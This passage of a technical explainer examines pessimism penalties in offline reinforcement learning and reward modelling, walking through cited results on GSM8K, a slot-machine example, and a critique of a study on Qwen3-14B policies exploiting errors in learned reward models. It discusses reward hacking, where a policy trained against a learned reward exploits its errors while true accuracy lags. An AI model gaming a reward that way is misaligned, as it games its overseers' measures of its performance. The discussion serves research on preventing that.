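| Below 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Above 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a familiar option scores 1, a genuine improvement scores 2, and a penalty is subtracted from the score of any unfamiliar option. If a false improvement scores 1.5, a penalty between 0.5 and 1 excludes it and keeps the genuine one. If it scores 3, no penalty can do both, and a penalty between 1 and 2 is worse than none because it excludes only the genuine improvement. Capping all scores at 2 would prevent this, since the same penalty would then exclude both improvements. A penalty above 2 keeps the policy on the familiar option, which avoids the false improvement but also rules out the genuine one.

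An engineer therefore needs to know how large the false gains are compared with the genuine ones, but the training data do not show this. Yu and colleagues could compare penalty strengths because GSM8K has an answer key. At $n = 512$, accuracy rose from 71.2% without a penalty to 76.0% at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 81.0% at $\lambda = 0.8$, then fell to 79.8% when the penalty replaced the reward entirely.

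Too much pessimism does the most harm when the data contain little good behaviour. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. All the data come from machine A, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble of models differ about ten times as much for machine B, so a strong penalty on this disagreement makes the agent choose A forever, even if B nearly always pays.

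An agent that tries B and then keeps the better machine can gain much more than it can lose. Suppose it plays 100 times and needs ten plays on B to decide correctly. If B pays 90% of the time, the agent wins 90 times on average instead of 50. If B pays 10% of the time, it wins 46 times on average instead of 50.

Ni and colleagues built a full algorithm without an explicit penalty on unfamiliar actions. Over 33 offline datasets it performed about as well as leading conservative algorithms, and on realistic tasks it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. Pessimism is better suited to expert data, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that pessimistic algorithms can do well on such data even with a wrong reward. The slot-machine agent also sees real payouts, an advantage that many policies trained on learned rewards lack. If it saw only a learned reward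 that overrated B, trying B would confirm the mistake.

### Conservative training before online optimisation

Engineers sometimes train a policy offline and then continue training it online against a learned reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staying close to familiar behaviour offline makes a policy a less safe starting point for the online stage.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization at three levels of conservatism, set by a coefficient $\beta$ that controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to its starting model. They then trained each policy online against the average score of three smaller reward models and measured its true performance by its accuracy on GSM8K.

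The measure of exploitation was the learned reward divided by its starting value, minus the accuracy divided by its starting value. This gap was summed over training, counting it only when it was positive.

| $\beta$ | Total exploitation damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training lowers the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its word choices are. The policy then produces a narrow range of responses on which the reward models disagree, and online training quickly exploits their errors.

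The measurements give this mechanism little support, since only the rising disagreement fits it. Entropy before online training was almost the same in all three policies, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative policy's entropy rose during online training. The paper's proposition is that entropy falls as $\beta$ increases, but its proof concludes that entropy rises. The most conservative policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's were.

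A more serious problem is that the damage figures are not a sound basis for comparing the policies, because the gap behind them fell as low as −3 million for the least conservative policy. The gap was negative for most of training, which means that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward relative to their starting values. A likely cause of the extreme values is that the first evaluation found no correct answers. The formula would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about 0.00000012, included only to avoid division by zero, so an accuracy of 36% would count as 3 million. Any correct answer would make the gap hugely negative and remove that evaluation from the damage total. The paper does not report the accuracies needed to check this.

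The design also does not establish the cause. Online training included a penalty for moving away from the offline policy, with a weight proportional to $\beta$, so the three runs differed both offline and online. The paper reports no repeated runs, and even if $\beta$ had no effect, three results would fall in increasing order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of $\beta$ and one combination of models, and call for more tasks. A more informative experiment would keep the online penalty's weight fixed, repeat each run with several seeds and report the accuracy itself.

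### Consequences for negative samples

Even if this result were reliable, it would not apply directly to negative samples. It would show that a conservatively trained policy can be a bad starting point for online training, whereas negative samples change the reward a policy maximises. The result could apply if an engineer trained a policy offline on SR-Reward and then continued training it online with a different learned reward.

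The trade-off in penalty strength also applies to SR-Reward, whose penalty is stricter in one respect. When engineers subtract a penalty from a learned score, an unfamiliar option can still be chosen if its score is high enough. SR-Reward's target for a noisy copy is always a fraction of the original's reward, so the copy never ranks above the original, even if the change is a large improvement. A milder decay narrows the gap but does not reverse the ranking.

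More demonstrations from the same expert would not remove this penalty either. Buckman and colleagues describe a similar problem in algorithms that penalise departures from the recorded policy. A penalty for uncertainty about a rare action shrinks once the data contain enough examples to judge it, but a penalty for rarity remains, so these algorithms may never find the best policy even with unlimited data. At a discount factor of 0.99, 1% of the full penalty is enough to reduce such an algorithm to pure imitation. SR-Reward's penalty may be weaker, but it also favours repeating the expert's actions over improving on them.
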